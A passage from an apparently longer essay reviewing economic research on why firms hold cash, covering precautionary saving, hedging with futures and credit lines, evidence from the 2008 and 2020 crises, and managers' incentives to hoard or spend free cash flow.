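The evidence on risk is less consistent. Firms in volatile industries held more cash than firms in calm ones. But when Opler and colleagues compared each firm with itself over time, higher volatility in its industry was associated with less cash. Perhaps volatile years use up reserves. Whatever the reason, the difference between firms does not show that a given firm saves more when its industry becomes riskier.

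Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2009), in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?*, give the best-known explanation of the long rise in cash. They found that the average cash ratio of US industrial firms more than doubled between 1980 and 2006, by which time the average firm could have repaid all its debts from its cash. They attributed the rise to riskier cash flows, more research, and lower inventories and receivables (bills that customers have yet to pay).

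The last of these is partly a swap of one flexible resource for another. A firm can sell its inventory or collect what its customers owe within months, so both are already fairly flexible. A retailer that cuts its inventory by $10 million and keeps the money has a higher cash ratio but no more resources in total. Part of the measured rise in cash therefore comes from firms converting resources they already had into a more flexible form.

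The debate over whether firms hoard cash resumed after the pandemic, when business cash rose sharply relative to the US economy. Economists at the Kansas City Fed defined hoarding as keeping more cash than a firm needs for liquidity or investment opportunities. Their 2024 analysis compared public companies' cash ratios at the end of 2019 and the end of 2023, controlling for firm size and industry. A firm whose investment opportunities were one standard deviation better had a cash ratio nearly 5 percentage points higher in 2023, compared with about 7 points in 2019. A one-standard-deviation difference in profitability was associated with a difference of 3 to 4 points in both years. Measures of risk had smaller effects, which also barely changed.

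They concluded that firms were not hoarding, since the motives for holding cash looked much the same as before. They also found that cash had spread out across firms early in the pandemic but was becoming concentrated again in the firms they judged best placed to use it.

This is reasonable evidence that the same firms continued to hold the most cash, but weaker evidence about whether firms held too much. If every company had added five points to its cash ratio for no good reason, the differences between companies would have stayed the same, and the test would not have detected the increase. We would also expect profitability to have a large effect if cash simply accumulates in the firms that earn it.

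Kansas City Fed economists found that precaution matters less than investment opportunities, but this result depends partly on how they defined "precautionary". They counted only the cash that firms hold against risk. In the theory, saving for an opportunity is also precautionary, and under that broader definition the largest effect they found supports the precautionary motive.

### What happens to an extra dollar

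Comparing levels of cash doesn't show whether firms save because outside money is costly. Almeida, Campello and Weisbach (2002), in *Corporate Demand for Liquidity*, proposed a sharper test. A firm that is not financially constrained can pay for every worthwhile project whatever its cash balance, so it has no particular reason to save when its income rises. A constrained firm has to weigh today's projects against future ones it may be unable to fund, so it should save part of each extra dollar. The paper's published version (2004) called this response the "cash flow sensitivity of cash".

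They estimated it for US manufacturers from 1971 to 2000, comparing each firm with itself over time and allowing for its size and investment opportunities. Nobody can observe financial constraint directly, so they sorted firms in four ways. They treated firms as constrained if they were in the bottom 30% by payouts or by size, or if they had debt but no credit rating for their bonds or for their commercial paper (short-term corporate debt). Almeida, Campello and Weisbach (2021), in *The Cash Flow Sensitivity of Cash*, later repeated the exercise on a fresh extract of the data. The table gives the cents that firms added to cash from each extra dollar of cash flow:

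| Firms sorted by | Constrained, 2004 | Unconstrained, 2004 | Constrained, repeat | Unconstrained, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payouts | 5.9 | −0.7 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Size | 6.2 | 1.0 | 9.3 | 0.3 |
| Bond rating | 5.8 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Commercial paper rating | 5.1 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 1.7 |

In the original study, constrained firms saved five or six cents of each extra dollar, and the estimates for the other firms were statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the repeat, the difference ran in the same direction in every comparison, although it shrank to one cent when firms were sorted by bond rating. Two newer indexes of constraint gave wider gaps of eight or nine cents. When Almeida and colleagues extended the data to 2019, the contrast held clearly for five of the six ways of sorting firms. It was weak for sorting by payouts, which they attributed to the boom in share buybacks, because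 a firm that pays out little may no longer be short of money.

Even constrained firms added less than 10 cents of each extra dollar to their cash balances. The rest went to other uses, such as investment or debt repayment.

Riddick and Whited questioned this method in 2009. They argued that a firm may spend cash rather than save it when its income rises, because its investment opportunities often improve at the same time. Researchers usually measure those opportunities by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the book value of its assets, and errors in Q could distort the estimate of saving. Almeida and colleagues re-estimated their results with two methods designed to correct for such errors. Constrained firms still saved more, and most estimates for unconstrained firms were still indistinguishable from zero.

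Ivo Welch proposed a different way to calculate the yearly changes, and this correction weakened the original findings more. With it, even unconstrained firms save part of their extra income, although the theory gives them no reason to. Constrained firms still save significantly more under almost every way of sorting firms, so the difference between the groups looks solid, but the original claim that unconstrained firms save nothing looks doubtful. Firms that seem to have easy access to money may be less sure of it than economists assume, or they may save for another reason.

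The sorting is crude, because a small firm without a credit rating may have no difficulty raising money. In *Why do firms hoard cash?*, Cho, McGowan and colleagues tried to measure constraint from what managers write. US-listed companies have to discuss their finances in their annual reports, and the researchers trained a language model, BERT, to recognise statements about difficulty raising money. Human reviewers labelled nearly 24,000 passages in rounds, concentrating on those that were hard for the model to classify. The finished model classified passages with 94% accuracy. It also recorded how severe each difficulty was and whether the firm already faced it or only expected to.

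Firms that expected trouble raising money saved part of their cash flow, while unconstrained firms and firms already having trouble did not. The result for firms already having trouble agrees with the simple one-period model, in which constrained firms save nothing. Sorting firms by size or credit rating mixes those preparing for a shortage with those already in one, which may help explain why earlier estimates were unstable.

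However, a firm's plans can affect how it describes its prospects. Managers who have already decided to build up cash have a reason to tell shareholders that money may be hard to raise next year. If they do, such warnings will be correlated with saving even when the firms could raise money easily.

### Why the average rose

A rise in the average cash ratio could mean that companies changed their behaviour, or that different companies joined the stock market. *Firm Selection and Corporate Cash Holdings* (Begenau and Palazzo, 2017) separates these two effects. Between 1979 and 2013 the average ratio rose by 15.1 percentage points. Newly listed companies added 32.9 points, while companies already on the market subtracted 17.8. Each new group of companies tended to arrive with more cash than the one before, and then gradually ran it down.

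To test what was different about the newcomers, Begenau and Palazzo drew random samples from the data in which research-intensive newcomers were no more common, and arrived with no more cash, than in 1974–78. The upward trend in cash almost disappeared. When they let either the share of research-intensive newcomers or their starting cash change as it actually had, cash rose, but it matched the real increase only when both changed.

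This explanation complements the precautionary motive by identifying where it operates. In Begenau and Palazzo's model, newly listed firms start with plenty of cash because they are not yet very profitable, have a lot of growth to pay for, and want to avoid the cost of issuing more shares. As they grow, they can rely more on their own earnings and need less in reserve. A 1979 rule change that encouraged US pension funds to back riskier ventures may have helped such firms reach the market.

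The size of the effect is uncertain. According to Darmouni and Mota, Begenau and Palazzo later estimated that precautionary saving by small, research-intensive firms accounts for half of the rise. But older evidence is also consistent with the effect. Opler and colleagues found little long-run change in the median between the 1960s and 1994 among firms of roughly constant size, with assets of about $100 million or $1 billion in 1994 dollars.

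Darmouni and Mota found a similar pattern among the largest companies. Financial assets were consistently more than 20% of total assets at technology companies and more than 30% at drug companies, compared with less than 10% elsewhere. Most of the growth in the total came from those two sectors becoming a larger part of the economy, and much less came from companies saving more relative to their size. This is an important qualification for instrumental convergence, because a typical company was running its reserve down while total corporate cash rose. The rising total therefore doesn't show that individual companies accumulate without limit.

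**Taxes on foreign profit.** Taxes may help explain why a company as established as Apple held so much cash, which new listings cannot. Until the end of 2017, US companies owed US tax on most foreign profits only when they brought the money home. Foley, Hartzell, Titman and Twite (2007) found that companies that would owe more tax for bringing profits home held more cash, and kept it abroad. Faulkender, Hankins and Petersen (2019) used government data on where multinationals kept their cash, and concluded that the precautionary motive explained cash held at home fairly well, but that low foreign taxes and profit shifting explained the growth of cash held abroad.

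The tax can lead a firm to keep cash whether or not it has a use for it. Suppose the tax would take 20 cents of each dollar brought home, and the firm expects a tax holiday before long. It may then do better to keep a dollar that is worth only 85 cents inside the firm, because its owners would get just 80 cents if it were paid out today. Cash kept for this reason looks the same on a balance sheet as cash held in reserve.

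Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson (2012), in *Multinationals and the High Cash Holdings Puzzle*, estimated how much cash US firms would have held if they had behaved like similar firms in the late 1990s. After the 2008 financial crisis, firms held more than this estimate by an average of 1.86% of assets, and only multinationals had seen this excess increase during the 2000s. Pinkowitz and colleagues thought the large amount of research multinationals do explained the increase better than tax did, though the pattern is also consistent with an effect of the tax.

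Darmouni and Mota help reconcile the two accounts by separating bonds from cash-like holdings. They attribute large companies' bond portfolios mainly to tax and their cash-like holdings to the need for liquidity. After a reform removed most of the tax in 2017, large companies sold bonds rather than cash-like holdings.

Azar, Kagy and Schmalz argued in 2016 that firms hold more cash largely because its carrying cost, the interest they give up by holding it, has fallen. Companies once kept much of their liquid money in accounts that paid no interest, which cost them more when interest rates were high. Rates then fell, and treasurers moved money into investments that paid a return. Azar and colleagues found that changes in the carrying cost tracked changes in US corporate cash over several decades.

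The theory predicts this, because the payout boundary rises as the carrying cost falls. This explanation also applies to companies with no foreign profits and no research. But a cost that fell for nearly everyone can't explain why drug companies hold so much more cash than retailers. The falling cost also fits poorly with Begenau and Palazzo's finding that companies that were already listed ran down their cash, unless they would have done so even faster had the cost not fallen.

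The fall in weighted cash ratios after 2020 is not enough to choose between these explanations. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which would once have made cash more expensive to hold. But much of that cash now earns interest, so higher rates also increase the return on holding it. The tax reform and the growth in research spending also came within a few years of the fall.

### Money that leaves

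A company with more cash than it can use can return it to shareholders. In 2024, the large US companies in the S&P 500 spent about $940 billion buying back their own shares and paid about $630 billion in dividends, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices. These payouts are hard to reconcile with the idea that organisations keep every resource they can get.

But many firms pay out nothing in a given year. In the sample of Opler and colleagues, dividends and buybacks averaged 1.7% of a firm's non-cash assets each year, and at least a quarter of the annual records showed none. The firms with the most cash paid out 2.3% on average, compared with 1.3% for those with the least. Part of that difference arises because the measure excludes cash from assets, which makes cash-rich firms look smaller than they are.

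A payout also does not always mean that a firm has reached its payout boundary. Companies sometimes buy back shares to make their results look better by raising earnings per share, as Almeida and colleagues point out, and they can do this without surplus cash. A firm can also fund payouts without drawing on its reserve. Apple borrowed heavily and paid large sums to its shareholders during the same years in which it built up one of the world's largest bond portfolios.

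## Cash as insurance: hedging demand, substitutes and crises

Two firms with the same average income and the same cost of outside money can still need very different reserves. A firm whose best investments come up in good years can usually pay for them from income, but one whose best investments come up in bad years has to find the money elsewhere. A firm's wish to have funds when it will need them most is called hedging demand. Saving cash is one way to meet it, but a firm can also repay debt, buy futures or insurance, or arrange a credit line.

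### Why a firm can behave as if it disliked risk

The owners of a large listed company are better protected from its risks than the owner of a single farm is from a bad harvest, because they can hold shares in many companies. An investor in an oil-equipment maker who worries about falling oil prices can also buy shares in a petrochemical firm, which gains from cheap oil. The equipment maker therefore seems to have no reason to spend money reducing a risk that its owners can offset themselves.

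*Risk Management* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1993) gives a reason for firms to hedge, which means taking a position that offsets a risk. If outside money costs more than a firm's own, hedging adds value when it leaves the firm with enough money for good investments. Their article for managers, *A Framework for Risk Management*, illustrates this with an invented company, Omega Drug. Omega sells half its products abroad, so its cash flow depends on the exchange rate. It cannot borrow more and does not want to issue shares, so it has to pay for research from its cash flow. Spending $100 million on research brings in $160 million later, and $200 million brings in $290 million. A third $100 million would bring in only another $70 million, so Omega never spends more than $200 million.

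The three exchange rates in the table are equally likely. The hedge is a currency contract that pays Omega $100 million if the dollar rises and costs it $100 million if the dollar falls.

| Dollar | Cash flow ($ million) | Value without hedge | Value with hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 160 | 290 |
| Stable | 200 | 290 | 290 |
| Weak | 300 | 390 | 290 |
| Average | 200 | 280 | 290 |

The contract adds nothing to Omega's average cash flow, but it adds $10 million to the company's average value. An extra dollar is worth $1.30 when Omega has between $100 million and $200 million, because it goes into research, but only $1 when Omega has more than that. Omega therefore loses more from a bad year than it gains from an equally good one, and it behaves as if it disliked risk even if its owners care only about the average. This happens whenever the marginal value of cash falls as a firm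 gets more of it.

But "disliking risk" is a slightly misleading description, because what the firm wants is money at the right time. Suppose a shipping company earns $150 million in a boom and $50 million in a slump, which are equally likely. It cannot raise outside money. In one of the two states it can buy ships that will return $1.50 for each dollar, up to a limit of $200 million, and in the other it has nothing worth buying. It can also sign a contract that moves money from one state to the other at fair odds. The table shows the average value of the company in millions of dollars:

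| Money available in boom / slump | Ships worth buying in the slump | Ships worth buying in the boom |
|---|---|---|
| 150 / 50 (no hedge) | 112.5 | 137.5 |
| 100 / 100 | 125 | 125 |
| 0 / 200 | 150 | 100 |

If the bargains appear in the slump, perhaps because rivals are selling their fleets, the company does best by moving all its money to the slump. Its owners then end up with either nothing or $300 million, a much wider range than without the hedge. If the bargains appear in the boom, even levelling out the company's income reduces its value.

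Real firms are usually somewhere in between. Froot and colleagues point out that when the oil price is low, an oil company has less income but also fewer wells worth drilling. In their example, Omega Oil should hedge only about half as much of its risk as Omega Drug. They also cite the machinery maker Caterpillar, which cut its yearly capital spending from $713 million to $229 million when a strong dollar hurt its sales in the early 1980s. By the time its spending recovered, it had lost ground to its Japanese competitor Komatsu. The Caterpillar case is only suggestive, though, because a strong dollar also made American factories a worse investment.

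### Saving cash or repaying debt

Analysts often subtract a firm's cash from its debt to get its "net debt", which treats saving a dollar and repaying a dollar of debt as equivalent. *Is Cash Negative Debt?* (Acharya, Almeida and Campello, 2006) showed that the two can differ for a financially constrained firm, and that which is better depends on the firm's hedging demand.

In their example, a firm has 10 in cash and no debt. Its existing business will bring in 150 in a good state (90% probability) or 50 in a bad state. Once it knows which state it is in, it may get the chance to make an investment that returns 10%. The firm can borrow against only 40% of what it will earn.

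The firm can wait and borrow when the opportunity arrives, or it can borrow now and keep the money as cash. If it borrows now, it promises to repay 100. Lenders would recover only 62.5 in the bad state, so they lend it only 96.25.

| | Cash held | Net debt | Can invest in good state | Can invest in bad state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | −10 | 125 | 53.6 |
| Borrow now | 106.25 | −10 | 118.3 | 113.8 |

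Net debt is the same either way, but if the firm borrows early, it invests 6.7 less in the good state and about 60 more in the bad one. The good state is nine times as likely, so these amounts balance on average, like insurance sold at a fair price. The lenders act as the insurers, since they lose money in the bad state and the firm compensates them in the good one.

Whether the firm should buy this insurance depends on when it expects to invest. Let *φ* be the chance that the opportunity exists in the good state and 1 − *φ* the chance that it exists in the bad one. Waiting is then worth

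0.6 × (2*φ* − 1)

more than borrowing now. If *φ* is above one half, the firm should keep its debt low and save its ability to borrow. If *φ* is below one half, it should borrow and hold cash. The probability of the bad state does not affect this choice, because lenders already include it in their price.

The argument holds only if the debt is risky, since lenders who are sure of full repayment are not insuring anything. Creditors must also be unable to claim all of the firm's cash. Under these conditions, a firm with large debts and a large cash balance may be doing what its owners want.

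Acharya and colleagues tested the theory on 20,146 annual records of US manufacturers from 1971 to 2001. To estimate whether each firm's opportunities tended to arrive in its good years or its bad ones, they correlated its cash flow with the median research spending in its industry. They did not use the firm's own investment because a constrained firm invests more whenever it has more money. They classed firms with a correlation below −0.2 as having high hedging needs and those with a correlation above 0.2 as having low needs.

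The table shows what constrained firms did with each extra dollar of cash flow left after depreciation, taxes, interest and dividends. The figures are changes in cents, and a minus sign means firms reduced their debt.

| Constrained firms, sorted by | High needs: cash | High needs: debt | Low needs: cash | Low needs: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payouts | +20 | +9 | +5 | −11 |
| Size | +26 | +6 | +6 | −14 |
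| Bond rating | +25 | +15 | +10 | −8 |
| Commercial paper rating | +19 | +6 | +5 | −28 |

Constrained firms with high hedging needs saved about a fifth to a quarter of each extra dollar and did not reduce their debt. Those with low needs mostly repaid debt, and their cash savings were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pattern was similar when the researchers measured opportunities by the industry's later sales growth. (The savings are larger than the five or six cents in the earlier study by Almeida and colleagues partly because this measure of cash flow excludes money the firm has already committed.)

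Unconstrained firms used 23 to 35 cents of each extra dollar to reduce debt and saved almost none of it. In theory, their hedging needs should make no difference. Firms with high and low hedging needs often differed in how much debt they repaid, but neither group consistently repaid more. This supports the theory less strongly than finding no differences would have.

The sorting is also noisy. With ten years of data, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.6 before we can be confident that it is not due to chance, so a cutoff of 0.2 must put many firms in the wrong group. But random sorting errors would normally make the groups look more alike, so they are unlikely to have produced the large difference among constrained firms.

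Both groups of constrained firms were preparing for future investment. Those with low hedging needs did it by keeping room to borrow, which does not appear in the cash ratio.

### Letting someone else hold the reserve

Insurance can reduce the total reserves that firms need. Suppose a hundred firms each face a 1% yearly chance of a fire that would cost $50 million. If each firm holds enough cash to cover its own fire, together they must hold $5 billion. If they pool the risk, and one fire does not make another more likely, a fund of $200 million would cover all the losses in more than 99% of years. Each firm would then contribute $2 million to the fund instead of holding $50 million.

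The saving depends on the firms needing the money at different times. If one event could burn down all hundred factories, the pool would have to hold the full $5 billion.

Futures contracts let firms protect themselves against price changes. An airline that agrees today on the price of next year's fuel can hold less cash in case fuel becomes expensive. But futures exchanges require traders to cover their losses every day, and Froot and colleagues warn that these payments can use up the cash a firm needs for investment. Bolton and colleagues express the cost of meeting this requirement as the money the firm must set aside multiplied by the marginal value of cash to the firm, so the same contract is more expensive for a firm that is short of cash. A firm can avoid daily payments by making a private contract with a dealer, but the dealer charges for the extra risk.

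These demands for cash can be very large. *Dynamic risk management* (Rampini, Sufi and Viswanathan, 2014) gives the example of Southwest Airlines when fuel prices collapsed in 2008. At the end of 2007, Southwest held $2.0 billion that other parties to its fuel contracts had deposited as security. A year later, the contracts had lost so much value that Southwest had returned that money and deposited $240 million of its own. The total outflow was about as large as all the cash the airline held at the end of 2007. Cheaper fuel would reduce Southwest's future bills, but the airline had to find the cash immediately.

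Futures and insurance also cover only risks that someone has thought of and can write into a contract. An airline can hedge the price of oil, but nobody sells a contract that pays out if its new routes are unpopular. Cash covers both problems, which is a large part of why it is flexible.

A credit line seems to offer the same flexibility as cash without the cost of holding it, as long as the bank honours the line. The 2011 model by Bolton and colleagues assumes the bank always does, and in that model a line more than halves the cash a firm should hold.

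Credit lines come with covenants, which are conditions the borrower must keep meeting. Sufi (2009), in *Bank Lines of Credit in Corporate Finance*, found that lines are a workable substitute for cash only for firms that maintain high cash flow, because banks often base covenants on cash flow. Firms with low cash flow are less likely to get a line and rely more on cash. In an earlier draft, Sufi reported that even firms with a line lose access to the unused part when their profits drop.

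A firm might need $10 million next year, either to buy a competitor if business goes well or to pay its staff if business collapses. At most one of these can happen, so $10 million in cash would cover either. If the bank would always honour a $10 million credit line, the firm could hold no cash at all. But if the bank withdraws the line when profits collapse, the firm still needs $10 million in cash to pay its staff. That cash could also buy the competitor, so the line does not reduce the reserve the firm needs.

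In a survey of finance chiefs in 29 countries, Lins, Servaes and Tufano (2010) found that firms hold spare cash mainly to protect against bad times and use credit lines mainly to pursue opportunities in good times. Acharya and colleagues predicted a similar division between cash and borrowing capacity.

### Why the poorest firms hedge least

Large firms hedge much more than small ones. In one sample of large US companies exposed to currency risk, which Rampini and colleagues cite, 75% of the largest quarter used currency derivatives (contracts whose value depends on exchange rates), compared with 17% of the smallest quarter. If firms hedged because outside money is costly, we would expect the opposite, since small firms tend to find it harder to raise money.

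Adriano Rampini and S. Viswanathan explain this with a model in which the firm needs money for investment at the time it hedges. In the 1993 model, the firm has no investment to make at that point, so hedging does not compete with anything. Hedging also involves promises to pay if prices move the other way, and the firm has to back those promises with collateral, meaning assets that the other party can take if the firm does not pay. Lenders want the same collateral, so a dollar's worth that secures a fuel contract cannot also secure a loan for a new aircraft.

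For example, a poor airline might have one spare dollar. Fuel next year is equally likely to be expensive or cheap. The airline could spend the dollar on a hedge that pays $2 if fuel is expensive, or on aircraft, which would bring in the same amount whether fuel is expensive or cheap.

Suppose the airline is so short of aircraft that the investment returns $1.50. The hedge returns only $1 on average, so it is the better choice only if a dollar would be worth more than three times as much to the airline when fuel is expensive as when it is cheap. A richer airline has already bought the aircraft it needs most, so its next dollar of investment returns only $1.05, and it should hedge if a dollar would be worth just 11% more when fuel is expensive. The poor airline may therefore be right not to hedge, even if expensive fuel would hurt it much more than the richer one.

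Rampini and colleagues tested this idea with the annual reports of 23 US airlines from 1996 to 2009. Fuel averaged about 20% of their operating costs, and most of the airlines disclosed how much of the next year's fuel they had hedged. They had hedged an average of only 20%, excluding cases in which a partner airline paid for the fuel.

Airlines with a higher net worth (assets minus debts) hedged more of their fuel. Individual airlines also hedged more when their own net worth rose, which differences in size or expertise between airlines cannot easily explain.

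Hedging fell most sharply when airlines got into serious trouble, which the researchers defined as a very low credit rating or, for airlines without a rating, bankruptcy. In the ten cases they found, airlines had hedged about 30% of their fuel two years before the trouble began and about 25% one year before. In the year it began, this fell to less than 5%. Two years later it had recovered to almost 20%.

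Delta, for example, cut its hedges from 65% of expected fuel costs in 2003 to 8% in 2004, according to Chicago Booth's *Why a troubled airline would abandon fuel hedging*. It filed for bankruptcy protection in September 2005, blaming its debt and high fuel prices.

The evidence counts against another explanation, that the owners of a failing company abandon hedging because they want to gamble. Owners keep the gains if fuel becomes cheap, while creditors bear most of the losses if it does not. Creditors who feared this would insist on more hedging, but Delta's bankruptcy court and creditors limited how much it could hedge. The link between wealth and hedging also remained when Rampini and colleagues excluded airlines in trouble. In the year the trouble began, 70% of these airlines wrote that a lack of collateral or a weak financial position limited their hedging, up from none two years earlier.

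Richer airlines generally hedged more even in periods when fuel prices were falling. If they had become rich because they hedged while prices were rising, the pattern should have reversed in those periods.

It is harder to tell whether troubled airlines chose not to hedge or could not find anyone willing to trade with them. They could still have bought options, which pay out if fuel becomes expensive and require no further payment. But options cost cash up front, and the one near-bankrupt airline known to have considered buying them found it could not afford to. That supports the view that such airlines needed their money for something more urgent, but it is a single case, and the whole study covers ten episodes of distress in one industry.

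The results concern fuel hedges, not cash, and the two may move in opposite directions. A troubled airline that gives up its fuel contracts recovers the collateral behind them and any profit they have made. Delta collected $83 million by closing its contracts early in 2004, giving up protection against rising fuel prices for cash it could use for any expense.

An agent's need for protection is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will buy. We should expect firms of middling wealth to hedge the most, because very rich firms have little need to hedge and very poor ones have better uses for their money. This fits Cho and colleagues' finding that firms saved before trouble arrived but not during it.

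### Did reserves pay off?

The financial crisis that began in August 2007 is a useful test because it started with the banks. For about a year, it reduced the supply of outside funding to ordinary companies before it severely reduced demand for their products. Duchin, Ozbas and Sensoy (2010), in *Costly external finance, corporate investment, and the subprime mortgage credit crisis*, found that companies cut investment significantly, after accounting for changes in their investment opportunities. The cuts were largest at companies that had low cash reserves, had high net short-term debt or were financially constrained.

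Companies that expected a crisis might have both saved more and planned their investment differently. Duchin and colleagues therefore repeated the test using the companies' cash holdings from up to four years earlier, when few people could have foreseen the crisis, and the result held. They also looked for the same pattern after the summers of 2003 to 2006, when there was no crisis, and did not find it. The effect weakened in the third quarter of 2008, as demand collapsed, which is what we would expect if cash mainly protects investments that are still worth making.

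This is good evidence that cash let firms keep investing when outside money was scarce. It does not show whether the reserves were worth their cost, because firms also paid to hold them in the years before the crisis. If holding a dollar costs one cent a year and a crisis comes once a decade, that dollar has to be worth at least $1.10 in the crisis to break even (ignoring interest). In the 2011 model, the marginal value of a dollar of cash reaches $1.10 only when a firm is close to running out of money.

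In early 2020 the pandemic suddenly cut off many companies' revenue. Fahlenbrach, Rageth and Stulz (2021), in *How Valuable Is Financial Flexibility when Revenue Stops?*, compared companies in the same industry. Share prices fell about 10 percentage points less for companies with more financial flexibility, meaning more cash and less debt, and the gap persisted when the market recovered. Because the comparison combines cash with low debt, it does not show how much of the benefit came from the cash.

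Companies also rushed to draw on their credit lines. Using daily data on US credit lines, Acharya and Steffen (2020) found that companies of every credit quality did this in the first phase of the crisis and increased their cash. After the authorities stepped in to stabilise markets, the highest-rated companies switched to raising cash from investors. If companies had thought an unused credit line was as good as cash, they would have had little reason to pay interest on money they did not yet need.

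*Bank liquidity provision across the firm size distribution* reports that small companies needed money in 2020 but drew much less on their credit lines than large companies did. Small companies' loan terms tended to leave the lender some discretion over whether to provide money, rather than committing it to do so.

When so many companies want their money at the same time, banks face the same problem as an insurer whose customers all make claims at once. Li, Strahan and Zhang (2020) found that US banks met the demand with the help of a large inflow of deposits and funding from the Federal Reserve. Part of the reserve that protected companies in 2020 was therefore outside the corporate sector, and a company that expects such support in the next crisis has less reason to save for it.

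## Managers who keep or spend what owners want back

Cash that protects a firm in a crisis also protects its managers' jobs, so managers and owners both want the firm to hold some reserve. Above the payout boundary, an extra dollar is worth more to the owners if it is paid out than if the firm keeps it, but the managers decide whether to pay it out.

### Jensen's argument

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, gave the best-known account of why managers might refuse to return cash to owners. It concerns free cash flow, the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. An agency cost is what owners lose because managers pursue their own aims and owners cannot monitor them perfectly. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls Jensen's work on conflicts between managers and owners the cornerstone of modern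 corporate finance.

Managers gain from growth in ways that owners do not. A larger company gives them more to control, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Many firms also reward middle managers with promotions instead of yearly bonuses, so these firms have to keep growing to create new posts.

A payout reduces the resources that managers control. It also makes the firm more likely to need outside money later, when investors will examine its plans and may refuse to fund them. Managers who pay for projects out of retained cash avoid this scrutiny. Owners benefit from the scrutiny, but for managers it is part of the cost of external finance. In the cash model of Bolton and colleagues, a higher cost of external finance raises the payout boundary, so we expect managers to prefer a higher boundary than owners do.

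Competition normally limits waste, because a firm with high costs loses customers to cheaper rivals. Jensen argued that this pressure is weakest in activities that earn unusually high returns, which also tend to generate the most free cash flow.

Suppose a mature company brings in $100 million a year and has only $30 million of good projects. Its managers spend the other $70 million on expansion that returns 80 cents for each dollar. The owners lose $14 million a year, which at a 10% discount rate makes the company worth $140 million less than it could be.

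Jensen's main remedy was debt. Managers who promise higher dividends can cut them later. If the company instead borrows $600 million at 10% and uses the money to buy back shares, it owes $60 million in interest every year, and lenders can take it to court if it does not pay. That leaves managers only $10 million a year to waste, so the owners lose $2 million instead of $14 million. But in a bad year that brings in only $80 million, the company would have to give up $10 million of its good projects to pay the interest.

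Takeovers also limit the waste. A buyer who stopped it altogether would gain $140 million. But if a takeover costs $50 million in fees and other expenses, managers can waste up to $5 million a year before anyone has a reason to attempt one.

Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. Consumption then fell, leaving the industry with too much capacity but very high profits. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had $48.5 billion in cash flow. They kept exploring, although estimates suggested that each dollar spent looking for oil brought in less than a dollar. They also bought unrelated businesses. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, and Exxon bought the office-equipment maker Vydec. Three large oil mergers later produced gains of more than $17 billion for shareholders.

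Many investments look foolish after prices fall, and Jensen accepted that some of the acquisitions failed through bad luck. Share prices when the spending was announced are better evidence, because they don't depend on hindsight. One study he cited found that between 1975 and 1981 oil companies' shares tended to fall when the companies announced more spending on exploration and development, while other industrial companies' shares tended to rise on news of more investment.

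Jensen also cited Gordon Donaldson's 1984 study of large companies, which concluded that their managers were maximising "corporate wealth" rather than the value of the firm. Donaldson defined corporate wealth as "the aggregate purchasing power available to management for strategic purposes", which in practice meant cash, credit and similar resources. Managers may want security, status, higher pay or success for a favourite product, and control over flexible resources helps with all of these. Because managers' aims vary more than shareholders' do, managers building up these resources for their own ends fits instrumental convergence better than a reserve held for the owners does. However, Donaldson studied only twelve companies.

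### Hoarding and empire-building

Jensen was mainly worried that managers would spend free cash flow on bad projects. Later researchers extended his argument to cash balances, reasoning that managers who value safety and freedom from scrutiny will let cash pile up. People often treat these as one prediction, but they imply different things about a poorly supervised firm:

| | Managers hoard | Managers build empires |
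|---|---|---|
| Cash balance | High | Low, once they have spent it |
| Investment and acquisitions | Normal | High |
| Payouts to owners | Low | Low |
| Value to owners of a dollar kept in the firm | Below $1 | Below $1 |

Empire-building means expanding a company beyond the size that is best for its owners. Managers who do this spend cash on factories and subsidiaries, which are less flexible than cash but remain under the managers' control. A low cash ratio is therefore weak evidence that managers are returning resources to owners. Managers can also save for years and then buy a competitor, so the same company may appear to be hoarding cash in one year's accounts and empire-building in the next.

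Both predictions are hard to test, mainly because Jensen's definition of free cash flow doesn't allow for precautionary saving. A firm that saves for its owners' benefit can therefore look like one whose managers are hoarding.

### Eleven firms that won lawsuits

A firm's income usually rises because its business is improving, which also gives it more reason to invest. To separate the effect of having more cash from the effect of better prospects, Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, looked for firms that had received a lot of money for reasons unrelated to their prospects. They started with 110 companies that had won or lost lawsuits between 1980 and 1986. Eleven remained after they removed those that had lost, those whose award was small, those whose case affected their current business and a few that lacked records. Several of the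 eleven were former makers of telephone equipment that had accused AT&T of unfair practices. The largest award went to Pennzoil, which received $2.3 billion from Texaco after taxes and legal fees.

The median award was worth 22% of the firm's assets. Most of these firms had poor prospects, and the median firm's market value was only about half the book value of its assets. Managers acting for the owners would probably have paid out most of the money. The table shows what the median firm did:

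| | Share of the award |
|---|---|
| Rise in yearly investment in plant and equipment | 6% |
| Acquisitions, from the year of the award to three years later | 101% |
| Rise in dividends | 0% |
| Share buybacks over the same period | 29% |
| Rise in long-term debt | 15% |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16% |

(Each row has its own median, so the rows do not add up to 100%.)

DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt-collection business after its award. Within two years it had sold two of its three new businesses. The buybacks also seem to have served managers. Firms often bought shares from large outside investors who might have challenged the managers, instead of making an offer to all shareholders. Berkey Photo, for example, paid its largest shareholder more than the market price. Three months earlier, that shareholder had been planning to raise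 its stake to 45%.

Some of the firms' behaviour has a more innocent explanation. After the awards, they closed more loss-making operations, which was expensive. UNC Resources spent about 54% of its award on cleaning up its uranium and mining sites. A firm short of money might have postponed such closures even if its managers were loyal to the owners. The acquisitions figure also includes purchases that firms would have made anyway, since the median firm had made acquisitions worth 10% of its assets in the four years before the award. Borrowing more to buy unrelated businesses is harder to justify. The sample was eleven mostly struggling firms, though, and healthier companies may use windfalls differently.

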